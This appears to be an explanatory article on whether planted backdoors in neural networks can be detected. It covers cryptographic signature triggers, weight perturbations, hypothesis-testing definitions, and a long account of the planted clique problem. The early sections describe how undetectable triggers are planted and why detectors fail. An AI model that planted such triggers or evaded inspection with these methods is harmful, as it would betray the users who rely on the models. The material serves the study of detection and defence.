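# Average-case hardness and the search for hidden triggers in trained neural networks

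## Hidden triggers, and finding them as a statistical test

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input pattern that changes a neural network's output in a way chosen by, and known only to, the person who planted it. On other inputs, the network behaves as its user expects. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are set by training. Anyone who trains the network or edits its weights afterwards can plant a trigger. Many users download trained networks from strangers and have to judge from the network itself whether it contains a trigger.

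Average-case complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, is relevant to that judgment. It studies signals in random data that no known fast algorithm can find. Since 2022, researchers have used it to prove, under certain unproved assumptions, that for some kinds of network no efficient algorithm can detect a planted trigger by inspecting the weights.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) cites an early demonstration from 2017, in which a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a sticker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret method for altering a few bits of any application, such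 as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but this test misses the backdoor because altered applications almost never turn up by chance.

### What the detector can see

A black-box detector can send inputs to the network and read the answers. A white-box detector also reads the architecture, every weight and, in the strictest version, the training data. Here both terms describe the detector's access, though much of the security literature uses them for the attacker's. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that hiding from a white-box detector is the stricter requirement, since such a detector can run the network itself and so do everything a black-box detector can.

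Goldwasser and colleagues hide a trigger from detectors that can only send queries by attaching a digital signature checker to an ordinary classifier. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The combined network treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer, and otherwise it does nothing. A detector limited to queries would therefore have to forge a signature to see any difference. This works for every classifier, and Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built it for images, with the message and signature in the least significant bits of the pixels. Someone who opens the network, however, may find the signature checker inside, so whether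 the trigger can be detected depends on the inspector's access.

### A signal made of coin flips

Training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights, so the network that a white-box detector examines is one draw from a probability distribution. A toy example has most of the features of the real problem.

A detector reads a list of 100 million numbers, roughly as many as a small language model has weights, and outputs "clean" or "planted". In a clean list, each number is an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. In a planted list, someone has then added 0.002 to some of the numbers and subtracted 0.002 from the others, following a sequence of plus and minus signs. The signs look like coin flips, but a pseudorandom generator, a standard cryptographic program, has computed them from a secret 128-bit key. The distribution of clean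 lists is called the null distribution, and the distribution of planted lists is called the planted distribution. The detector's advantage is the probability that it outputs "planted" on a planted list minus the probability that it does so on a clean one. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) scores practical detectors the same way, as the rate of true alarms minus the rate of false ones.

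The key holder finds this signal easily. She regenerates the signs, multiplies each number by its sign, adds up the results and divides by 10,000, the square root of the list's length. On a clean list, this score follows a standard Gaussian distribution. On a planted list, it is centred on 20, so her advantage is almost exactly 1.

A detector with unlimited time but no key can compute the score for each of the 2^128 possible keys. The highest score is about 13 on a clean list, while the true key scores about 20 on a planted list, so a threshold of 16 separates the two cases almost perfectly.

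A detector with neither the key nor unlimited time can still add up the squares of the numbers. Planting raises the expected sum by 400, but the sum fluctuates by about 14,000 from list to list, so the advantage is only about 0.011. If the signs were true coin flips, no test, however slow, would do noticeably better. A fast test that did do noticeably better on the generator's signs could therefore tell the generator's output from coin flips, which cryptographers design generators to prevent. This kind of argument, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another, is called a reduction, and almost every hardness result about hidden triggers uses one.

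"Fast" here refers to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Trying every key is not fast in this sense if the key's length grows as even a small power of the list's length. In the toy example, if the planter shifts each number by less than about 0.0013, even exhaustive search fails, because some wrong key scores as high by luck. If the shift is above about 0.02, the sum of squares is a good test. The range in between is the statistical-computational gap, where unlimited computation finds the signal but no known polynomial-time algorithm does. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys the many problems that divide in this way into an "impossible", a "hard" and an "easy" range.

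This example relies on average-case hardness. Much of complexity theory concerns the worst inputs, and a problem can be hard in that sense even if an algorithm solves all but a few rare instances. That is not enough for a planter, who draws a secret at random and needs it to stay hidden in the particular network she ships, so typical draws must be hard. The secret also has to be random, because a trivial algorithm could have a fixed secret written into it, as Wein notes for a related problem.

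The same observation limits what any such theorem can establish about one particular network. For any single network, either a very short program that always outputs "planted" or one that always outputs "clean" is correct. Hardness is a property of distributions, so anyone applying a hardness result to a given network has to ask which distribution it came from.

### Four choices behind the question

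To turn "Does this network contain a trigger?" into a test with a definite answer, one must specify a clean distribution, a planted distribution, the detector's access and the goal. Pichler and colleagues define such a test for triggers that enter through poisoned training data. A fair coin flip determines whether the training data are clean or contain a share of poisoned examples. After training, the detector receives the weights and some fresh clean data, and guesses whether the training data were poisoned.

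If a detector knew both data distributions exactly and could see the training set, its best test would err with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned training sets. TV is the largest advantage any test can have in distinguishing two distributions, however long it computes, so computational hardness matters only where TV is well above 0.

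Pichler and colleagues prove that no detector works against every planter when the number of possible data points is infinite. For every detector, there is some pair of clean and poisoned data distributions on which it does no better than chance, even if it knows the clean distribution exactly and the poisoned examples differ strongly from the clean ones. When the number of possible data points is finite, a detector with any fixed error rate below one half needs a training set whose size grows at least in proportion to the square root of that number. For images, the number of possible data points is the number of colour levels raised to the power of the number of pixels times the number of colour channels, so even its square root is astronomically large. A working detector therefore always relies on some assumption about the planter, whether or not its designers state it. Pichler and colleagues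 stress that detection remains possible in specific scenarios.

In this theorem, each detector has some attack that defeats it, possibly a different attack for each detector, and computing time plays no role. A cryptographic result gives one planting method that defeats every polynomial-time detector, including detectors whose designers know the method and lack only the planter's random choices. The cryptographic result is much stronger against efficient detectors, but it holds only for the particular pair of distributions in its proof.

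### Detecting, recovering and certifying

Readers most often overlook the choice of goal. A detector decides whether someone has planted a trigger. A recovery algorithm finds the trigger. A certifier proves that a network has no trigger, which complexity theorists call refutation. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (Bresler and Jiang, 2023) defines all three for hidden structures in random graphs, and the same distinctions apply to networks.

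Any method that certifies networks as free of triggers can also be used to detect triggers. A certifier must never pass a network that has a trigger, and it must pass a fair share of the clean ones. A detector can run the certifier on an unknown network and output "planted" whenever the certifier refuses. This flags every planted network, so the detector's advantage equals the share of clean networks that pass. Certification is therefore hard wherever detection is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to robustness, the property that no small change to an input flips the network's answer. If some ideal training method always produced robust networks, an undetectable trigger for that method would yield networks in which every input has a small change that flips the answer, and no efficient algorithm could tell them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier that never passed a non-robust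 network would therefore have to refuse nearly all the robust ones too.

Recovery implies detection only if clean networks have no trigger of the kind in question and a recovered trigger can be checked. The toy example meets both conditions. A key that scores 20 is proof of planting, because clean lists have no such key. If the planter had shifted each number by only 0.001, however, the true key would score about 10. A clean list has more than 10^15 keys that score at least that high, so finding one would not be evidence of planting.

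This failure also occurs in real networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) plant a pattern that can be added to any input and barely changes the output, even though the new input is far from the original. An unlimited search would find such a pattern in a planted network, but it would also find one in nearly every clean network, and the distributions of planted and clean networks are so close that no test reliably separates them. Ordinary image classifiers pose a similar problem, because many of them can be made to change an answer by small input changes that nobody planted. A reconstructed candidate trigger is therefore little evidence of a planted one unless the same program has also been run on clean networks and found weaker candidates there.

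When clean networks contain working triggers of their own, an outsider might still find a trigger as good as the planter's, even if the backdoor is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the planter's advantage by backdoor strength. In their setting a good trigger brings two outputs close together, so backdoor strength is the smallest distance that any efficient attacker without the secret can achieve, divided by the distance that the planter guarantees. The secret gives the planter an advantage only if this ratio exceeds 1.

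Detection implies neither recovery nor certification. In the toy example, the sum of squares gives slight evidence of planting but no information about the key. Bresler and Jiang study a case where the gap between detection and the other two tasks is much wider. They join each pair of n points with probability 1/2, except within a random group of k points, where the probability is higher. If k is n^0.7 and the increase is n^−0.3, the group adds links in proportion to n^1.1, while the total number of links fluctuates only in proportion to n. For large n, counting the links therefore reveals that a group was planted, but not where it is. The standard conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the group at this strength, though exhaustive search could. Certifying that a clean graph has no group this dense faces the same barrier. Bresler and Jiang derive part of this gap from a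 variant of the planted clique conjecture, a well-known hardness assumption.

A defender can also try to catch the trigger when it arrives as an input, rather than detect it from the weights alone. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats this as a game in which the attacker changes a function on one input and the defender tries to recognise that input during use. The defender can succeed in this game because the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A theorem that rules out detection from the weights does not by itself rule out this defence.

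### The formal definitions of undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues define a hidden trigger through three algorithms. Train, the honest training procedure, draws examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h with outputs +1 or −1. Backdoor, the planter's version, returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). All three depend on a size parameter n, which one can think of as the dimension of the problem.

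The trigger is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, no polynomial-time algorithm A can tell the output of Backdoor from the output of Train:

|Pr[A outputs 1 on h] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h̃]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The left side is the advantage of A. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of the training, the planting and A itself. The right side stands for a quantity that cryptographers call negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n.

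The two kinds of undetectability differ in A's access to the classifier. In the black-box kind, A can only submit inputs and read the classifier's answers. In the white-box kind, A receives a complete explicit description of the classifier, which for a neural network means all the weights and connections. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker, statistic-access version, in which A sees only averages over the data, such as the classifier's expected error.

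Under this definition, the planted classifier must be about as accurate as the honest one, or a detector could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. The definition is also relative to Train, so calling a backdoor "undetectable" is incomplete without specifying the training procedure. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues speak of a "natural" training algorithm. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adopts the same definition, and its theorem also has to specify a training procedure.

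### Vanishing and negligible advantage

Some papers don't require the advantage to be negligible. Choudhary and colleagues call an attack undetectable if every polynomial-time detector has advantage o(1), meaning that the advantage tends to 0 as the network's layers grow wider. Bogdanov and colleagues also use o(1), but for total variation distance. An advantage of 1/log n is o(1), but it is still about 0.05 at n = 100 million.

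The planted networks of Bogdanov and colleagues show the difference. Their first layer is a matrix of m rows and n columns with Gaussian entries, where m is much smaller than n. Planting almost removes one component from each row, which lowers the expected sum of squared weights from mn to about mn − m. The sum fluctuates by about √(2mn), so a detector that adds up the squares has an advantage of order √(m/n). The paper proves that no detector, fast or slow, improves on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The advantage vanishes as n/m grows, but it is not negligible, and when n is 100 times m it is on the order of a tenth.

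An advantage that small is of little use to someone who inspects a single network, but inspecting many networks can amplify it. If a supplier plants triggers either in all its networks or in none, and draws fresh randomness for each, an advantage of ε per network becomes substantial after about 1/ε² networks. In the toy example, pooling 8,000 lists raises the advantage from 0.011 to about 0.8. If the advantage per network is negligible, it stays negligible after pooling any polynomial number of networks. Whether a theorem guarantees a negligible advantage or only a small one therefore matters to a repository that screens thousands of uploads, but matters little to a user with one downloaded file.

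The strength of the guarantee depends on the underlying assumption. Under the planted clique conjecture as Bresler and Jiang state it, the advantage of every polynomial-time test tends to 0, but at no specified rate. Choudhary and colleagues, whose proof relies on that conjecture, acknowledge that their guarantee has the same weakness. They add that known algorithms that run faster than exponential time rule out a negligible bound. Assumptions about lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie much of modern cryptography, do support negligible bounds.

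### When the clean distribution is wrong

In the toy example, the sum of squares gives a slight advantage only because the clean numbers have a variance of exactly 1. If clean lists varied in scale by a tenth of a percent, as they easily might if different people produced them, the sum of squares would move by about 200,000 from list to list, while planting moves it by 400. A detector tuned to the ideal clean distribution would flag clean lists with a slightly large scale and pass planted lists with a slightly small one. Its advantage, measured on the ideal distribution, would be correct but would not show how well it works on the lists that people actually receive. The evaluation of a trigger detector has the same problem if all the clean networks come from one training recipe and all the planted ones from another, because the detector can succeed by telling the recipes apart.

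The error can also make detection look harder than it is. Bresler and Jiang deliberately change the null distribution by raising the density of links in the clean graph until its expected number of links matches that of the planted graph. Counting links then fails, and detection becomes harder even though the planted graph has not changed. This step is valid in their proof that recovery is hard, because a recovery algorithm only has to work on planted graphs. It would not show that planted graphs are hard to tell from the original clean ones.

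Researchers dispute this for networks. Bogdanov and colleagues object to an earlier construction in which even the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits, which are scrambled to conceal how they work. The planted networks are indistinguishable from those honest ones, but a user who knows that ordinary training never produces such circuits could reject both kinds without rejecting any ordinarily trained network. Networks with trained weights raise a milder form of the problem because nobody can write down their clean distribution. Choudhary and colleagues substitute one of their own that "need not" match what training produces.

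Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences were tested only on networks that had a trigger, with no report of how often they flag a clean one. A program that outputs "planted" for every network would get a perfect score in such an evaluation, even though its advantage is 0.

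## Planted clique: a signal that is present but hard to find

In the toy example, a cryptographic key hides the signal. Planted clique uses no key, and its secret is a random set of points in a network. Researchers have looked for a fast way to find that set since the early 1990s, but have found none that works when the set is below a certain size. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues that their backdoor is undetectable depends on the conjecture that no such method exists.

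A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge. In the clean distribution, there are n vertices, and a fair coin flip for each pair decides whether it has an edge. In the planted distribution, someone draws a clean graph, picks k vertices uniformly at random and adds every missing edge among them. The detector takes one graph, n and k as input and outputs "clean" or "planted". A recovery algorithm must output the k chosen vertices.

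### How large cliques get by chance

Random graphs contain cliques that nobody planted. A given set of k vertices has k(k−1)/2 pairs, so it forms a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). There are at most (en/k)^k such sets, so the expected number of k-vertex cliques in a clean graph is at most

[(en/k) · 2^(−(k−1)/2)]^k

The bracket falls below 1 roughly when 2^(k/2) exceeds n, that is, when k exceeds 2 log₂ n. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) uses this bound to show that, for any fixed ε > 0, a clean graph almost never contains a clique of (2 + ε) log₂ n vertices. A detector with unlimited time can therefore search for a clique of that size and output "planted" if it finds one.

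For n = 1,000,000, 2 log₂ n is just under 40, which is a little too high an estimate of the largest clique's size. A clean graph has on average about 130 cliques of 33 vertices but only 0.0005 cliques of 34, so its largest clique almost always has 33 vertices.

A much smaller planted clique cannot be detected. A clean graph on a million vertices already has more than 10^44 cliques of 20 vertices, so adding one more makes no difference that a test could measure. Wein cites a proof that detection is impossible when the clique has fewer than 2 log₂ n vertices, and expects that recovery is impossible there too, but knows of no proof.

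### What exhaustive search costs

In a graph with n = 1,000,000 vertices, a planted clique of 500 vertices contains cliques of every smaller size, so an exhaustive search only has to look for 40 vertices that are all connected to each other, rather than go through all 2^n sets of vertices. There are fewer than n^40 sets of 40 vertices, and 40 is about 2 log₂ n, so the running time is n to the power of a multiple of log n. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but grows far more slowly than an exponential. Here, the number of 40-vertex sets has 193 digits, while 2^n has 301,030.

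A better search builds cliques one vertex at a time and drops every set that is not a clique. The number of steps it takes is roughly the number of cliques in the graph, about n^(½ log₂ n) to leading order. According to *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026), no known algorithm for finding a largest clique in a random graph has a better exponent. A clean graph on a million vertices has about 10^47 cliques, far too many to list, but one on 4,096 vertices has only about 4 × 10^16, which a large computing cluster could list. Hardness here describes how the running time grows with n, so it doesn't rule out an exhaustive search of a small graph.

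Finding large natural cliques also appears to be hard. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds any vertex connected to all the earlier ones. Each step eliminates half the remaining candidates, so the algorithm stops after about log₂ n vertices, half the size of the largest clique. In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could beat this by any fixed percentage, and the question is still open. Le and colleagues found a faster search for cliques only slightly above the greedy size. For cliques 10% larger than that size, the exponent in its running time is a hundredth of the previous method's, but the running time is still quasi-polynomial.

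### Counting edges and degrees

Much larger planted cliques are easy to detect, and the simplest test counts edges. A clean graph on a million vertices has about 250 billion edges, with a standard deviation of about 354,000. Planting a clique on k vertices adds about k²/4 edges. For k = 2,000, this adds a million edges, and a threshold on the count has an advantage of about 0.84. The advantage is about 0.28 for k = 1,000 and about 0.003 for k = 100. The shift is about 0.7k²/n standard deviations, so edge counting has a constant advantage whenever k is a fixed multiple of √n (1,000 here).

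Unlike counting the graph's edges, counting each vertex's neighbours can locate the clique. A vertex's number of neighbours, or degree, averages 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, and being in the clique raises it by about k/2. If k is 1,000, a typical clique vertex has a degree one standard deviation above the average, but about 160,000 vertices outside the clique have degrees at least that high. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov (1998), in *Finding a Large Hidden Clique in a Random Graph*, credit Kučera with observing that the clique vertices almost surely have the highest degrees once k exceeds a constant times √(n log n). For a million vertices, this requires a clique of roughly 9,000.

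### The spectral method

The method of Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov uses which vertices are connected, not just how many edges each vertex has. The graph can be written as an n × n matrix with +1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge, −1 for every other pair, and 0 on the diagonal. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures how strongly its entries line up along any single direction. In a clean graph it is about 2√n, or 2,000 for a million vertices, and it typically varies by less than 1 from graph to graph.

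A planted clique fills a k × k block of the matrix with +1s, and that block alone has an eigenvalue of about k. Random matrix theory predicts that when k exceeds √n, the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix rises to about k + n/k. When k = 1,500, this eigenvalue is about 2,167, and the test is almost perfect. When k is below √n, the largest eigenvalue stays at about 2,000, as in a clean graph.

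Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov recover the clique using an eigenvector, which assigns a number to each vertex. They take the k vertices with the largest numbers, most of which belong to the clique, and then keep every vertex connected to at least three quarters of that set. They prove that this works for k ≥ 10√n. At a million vertices, their guarantee therefore starts at a clique size of 10,000, which is no better than picking the vertices with the highest degrees. The gain over using degrees is a factor of √(log n), which matters in theory but grows very slowly.

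### Buying smaller cliques with more time

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also showed how to find a planted clique whose size is any fixed multiple of √n, however small the multiple. Suppose a million vertices hide a clique of 500, which is too small for the eigenvalue test. If someone guesses three vertices of the clique, their common neighbours include the rest of the clique but only about an eighth of the other vertices. That leaves 497 clique vertices among about 125,000. Since √125,000 is about 354, the clique is now large enough for the eigenvalue test. A random triple lies inside the clique about once in eight billion tries, so the search is slow but feasible.

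Each halving of k multiplies the running time by about n. Finding a clique of ε√n vertices therefore takes time n^(O(log 1/ε)), which is polynomial for every fixed ε. But reaching k = n^0.4 takes about 0.1 log₂ n halvings, a number that grows with n, so the running time becomes quasi-polynomial. Because the difficulty increases gradually below √n, a clique slightly smaller than that in a graph of moderate size may still be found with enough computation.

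The best algorithms at this scale are from Kunisky and Mao's *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026). They use signed counts of small patterns, such as trees on a few vertices. For every way of placing a pattern in the graph, they multiply together the +1s and −1s of the pairs it uses, then add up the products. In a clean graph the products cancel on average, while every placement inside a planted clique contributes +1. Using more kinds of pattern strengthens the signal relative to the noise, but the sum must remain quick to compute.

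With trees alone, this method matches a 2015 algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari, which finds cliques of about 0.61√n vertices in little more than n² steps. Kunisky and Mao add a richer family of tree-like patterns and reach 0.332√n in time n^ω, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps). They note that their algorithm would take little more than n² steps if ω were 2, as has long been conjectured. In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method which shows that ω is at most 9/4, so the clique algorithm runs in time of about n^2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that method, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a November preprint in which OpenAI argues that ω is exactly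 9/4. A computer has checked only part of that argument. If the argument is correct, the conjecture is false, and faster matrix multiplication cannot bring the clique algorithm's running time below about n^2.25.

These thresholds apply in the limit of very large n. The proof covers patterns of at most log n/(5 log log n) vertices, which is about one when n is a million, so 332 is not a prediction for a graph of that size. For still smaller cliques, Kunisky and Mao reduce the running time, but it still grows by a factor of about n each time the clique size halves.

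### The planted clique conjecture

The conjecture concerns cliques smaller than √n by a factor of some power of n. In the detection form that Havlicek and colleagues use, k is n^(1/2−ε), rounded down, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, and the conjecture is that the advantage of every polynomial-time algorithm, including randomised ones, tends to 0 as n grows. The advantage cannot be negligible for all of these algorithms, because counting edges alone gives an advantage proportional to k²/n, which here is n^(−2ε), a fixed power of n.

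The conjecture has several versions. Kunisky and Mao's version rules out only polynomial-time algorithms whose error rates both tend to 0. Other versions are about finding the clique itself. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) proves that most of the versions imply one another, including those about finding the clique almost always, finding it with non-negligible probability, and detecting it with a small or large probability of success. The gap between detection and recovery that Bresler and Jiang study for partly connected groups therefore does not arise for full cliques in the conjectured hard range.

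Nobody can expect a proof of the conjecture soon, because it would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, so finding the largest clique would be easy in every graph and the conjecture would be false. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle the conjecture, because it would concern the worst graphs and not random ones.

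### Evidence from restricted classes of algorithm

Since nobody can rule out all fast algorithms, researchers have proved that particular kinds fail.

The earliest such result is Mark Jerrum's 1992 analysis of the Metropolis process, a random walk that holds a clique and repeatedly adds or removes a vertex, with a preference for larger cliques. Jerrum proved that the walk can take more than polynomial time to get much beyond log₂ n vertices, even if the graph contains a planted clique of size n^(1/2−ε). This is probably because so few of the vertices that the walk could add belong to the planted clique. With a million vertices and k = 1,000, only about one in a thousand do, so the walk fills its clique with other vertices and gets stuck at around 20. Jerrum's result is weak evidence for the conjecture, since the process also fails on planted cliques at multiples of √n where the spectral method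 succeeds. Kunisky and Mao note that a variant of the process does find cliques of that size.

Statistical-query algorithms are a much broader class. Such an algorithm chooses functions and receives only their averages over the data distribution, each with a small error. A single graph does not consist of independent samples, so Vitaly Feldman and colleagues studied a related problem in which each sample is one vertex's list of connections. With probability k/n, the vertex belongs to a hidden group and its list includes all k members of a hidden set. They proved that, for k below n^(1/2−ε), any statistical-query algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries if the answers are about as accurate as n samples would allow. Most standard methods, including counts and spectral methods, have a statistical-query form. Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations exactly, does not, so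 the result does not rule out an algebraic attack of that kind. The result also does not apply directly to the original problem, which has only one graph.

The sum-of-squares result of Boaz Barak and colleagues does apply to the original graph. Sum-of-squares programs are a hierarchy of convex optimisation problems that can certify that a graph has no clique of a given size. The program of degree d runs in time n^(O(d)), and higher degrees are more powerful. On a clean graph, the degree-d program cannot exclude a clique of size

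n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n))

for some constant c, although the largest clique actually has only about 2 log₂ n vertices. The program cannot exclude a clique of that size on a planted graph either, because the graph contains one, so this test gives the same answer in both cases. For any fixed d, the bound eventually covers every k of the form n^(1/2−ε). An algorithm designer who wants to get past it must let d grow in proportion to log n, and the running time is then quasi-polynomial, like that of exhaustive search. Kunisky and Mao point out that the bound leaves a narrow strip just below √n uncovered. A clique of √n/log n vertices falls in this strip, although the conjecture in the form above makes no claim about cliques of that size.

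Low-degree polynomials in the edge variables, a class that includes the signed counts of Kunisky and Mao, also fail below √n. All these results concern known techniques, which overlap, so the results should not count as fully independent confirmations. They do not rule out a new kind of polynomial-time algorithm, and they do not automatically apply to quantum computers. Havlicek and colleagues know of no comparable barrier for quantum algorithms that receive one ordinary graph.

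### The state of the problem in late 2026

In 2026, human researchers refuted some long-standing hardness assumptions and AI systems refuted others. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case. Complexity theorists had used it to argue that finding a k-vertex clique in an arbitrary n-vertex graph takes time of roughly n^k. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that such consequences may still be true but have lost their main support. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding cliques in hypergraphs, whose edges join three or more vertices, that is faster than exhaustive search by a fixed power of n.

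Neither result directly threatens the planted clique conjecture. Both concern worst-case inputs, and exhaustive search for a planted clique already takes less than exponential time, namely n raised to a multiple of log n. To refute the conjecture, an algorithm would have to reduce that exponent to a constant, so dividing the running time by a fixed power of n would not be enough.

OpenAI's October release contained solutions to 372 open problems, less than a tenth of those the company gave its model, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from that release centred on theoretical computer science, lists a proof of the unique games conjecture, another central hardness assumption, but nothing on planted clique. This omission does not show that the model tried planted clique and failed. On November 24, Le and colleagues reported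 that there was still no known polynomial-time algorithm for k much smaller than √n.

The refutations weaken one argument for the conjecture. Its supporters often cite decades of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm, but the exponential-time hypothesis had a similar record until October 2026. The lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms are theorems, so the refutations don't affect them.

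Cryptographers have begun to build on the conjecture. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, constructed a public-key encryption scheme, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. They transform a random graph into a system of equations with a hidden structure that serves as the secret. Their version of the conjecture is stronger in that it must hold against algorithms that take somewhat more than polynomial time, namely n^((log n)^α) for some α between 0 and 1. It is also weaker, because it only has to hold for one clique size n^δ with δ below 1/2, and even δ = 0.001 would do.

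The scheme also assumes that random-looking sparse linear equations with some corrupted answers are hard to distinguish from equations with entirely random answers. At the scheme's noise level, this second assumption is not known to give public-key encryption on its own. Whether planted clique alone can give it remains open.

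## Calculating what low-degree polynomials can detect

Low-degree polynomials are among the algorithms that fail to detect planted cliques much smaller than √n. The proof is a short calculation that researchers also use on many other problems to predict where fast algorithms stop being able to detect the planted structure. The calculation requires a null distribution simple enough to write down and a planted distribution whose averages one can compute.

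### The likelihood ratio

Let Q be the null distribution and P the planted one. The likelihood ratio of a graph X is

L(X) = P(X) / Q(X)

For a planted clique of exactly k vertices, L(X) is the number of k-vertex cliques in X divided by the average number in a clean graph, so its average over clean graphs is 1. By a classical theorem of statistics, the test that outputs "planted" when L(X) exceeds some threshold detects at least as many planted graphs as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. But this test requires counting cliques, and nobody knows how to do that quickly.

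The size of L limits how well any test can do, fast or slow. The size of a function f, written ‖f‖, is the square root of the average of f² over clean graphs. If a test raises a false alarm on a fraction α of clean graphs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that it catches at most a fraction ‖L‖√α of the planted ones. With ‖L‖ = 2, a test with one false alarm in 10,000 catches at most 2% of planted graphs. If ‖L‖ stays bounded as n grows, no test can bring both error rates to 0. Merrill and Tsilivis call this the second moment method in *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*.

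When exhaustive search can detect the clique, ‖L‖ must grow without bound, so its growth gives no information about fast tests. The low-degree method applies the same argument to a smaller class of functions.

### From all functions to polynomials

As in the spectral method, record each pair of vertices as +1 if it has an edge and −1 if not. A polynomial of degree at most D is a weighted sum of products of at most D of these entries. It makes a good test if planting shifts its average by many times its standard deviation on clean graphs. The low-degree advantage is the largest such shift:

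Adv(D) = max |E_P f − E_Q f| / √Var_Q(f)

The maximum is over all polynomials f of degree at most D, and E_P and E_Q are averages over planted and clean graphs. This number can be far above 1, unlike the advantage of a test, which is a difference of probabilities.

There is a formula for the maximum. For any function f, E_P f = E_Q[L·f], because multiplying by L turns clean probabilities into planted ones. Let L^(≤D) be the projection of L onto the polynomials of degree at most D, meaning the one with the smallest average squared distance from L over clean graphs. The remainder, L − L^(≤D), is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree at most D, so L^(≤D) can replace L in the equation. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

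Adv(D) = ‖L^(≤D) − 1‖

and L^(≤D) itself is a polynomial that reaches the maximum. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, notes when the advantage is exactly 0. When the clean entries are fair coin flips, this happens if and only if every D entries of a planted graph also behave like D independent fair coin flips.

Some papers, including *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020), use the norm ‖L^(≤D)‖ without subtracting 1. The square of this norm is 1 + Adv(D)², so the advantage tends to 0 when the norm tends to 1.

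### Why polynomials cover so many tests

The number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries. The sum of the squared row sums, which measures how unevenly the edges are spread over the vertices, has degree 2. A signed count of triangles has degree 3, and a signed count of any pattern with D edges has degree D.

Polynomials in a matrix's entries can approximate its largest eigenvalue, which is not itself a polynomial. Programs often compute this eigenvalue by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix until the direction with the largest eigenvalue dominates. After t rounds, each coordinate of the vector is a polynomial of degree at most t in the matrix's entries.

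The sum of the 20th powers of all the eigenvalues is likewise a polynomial of degree at most 20. For a clean graph on a million vertices, this sum is about 16,000 × 2,000^20. A planted clique of 3,000 vertices raises the largest eigenvalue from about 2,000 to about 3,333. The 20th power of that eigenvalue alone is about 27,000 × 2,000^20, so the sum more than doubles.

The degree in this example, 20, is about log₂ of 1,000,000. When one eigenvalue exceeds n others by a fixed percentage, raising them all to a power proportional to log n makes it outweigh the others combined. Polynomials of degree around log n therefore include good approximations to spectral methods, which run in polynomial time.

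The match between degree and running time is only approximate. A polynomial of fixed degree D in the entries of a graph has at most about n^(2D) terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time. At degree log n, the number of terms is no longer polynomial. Power iteration avoids writing out the terms, but most polynomials of that degree have no known shortcut. A proof that all polynomials of degree slightly above log n fail therefore rules out many slow tests too. It does not rule out Gaussian elimination, which has no good low-degree approximation.

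### The planted clique calculation

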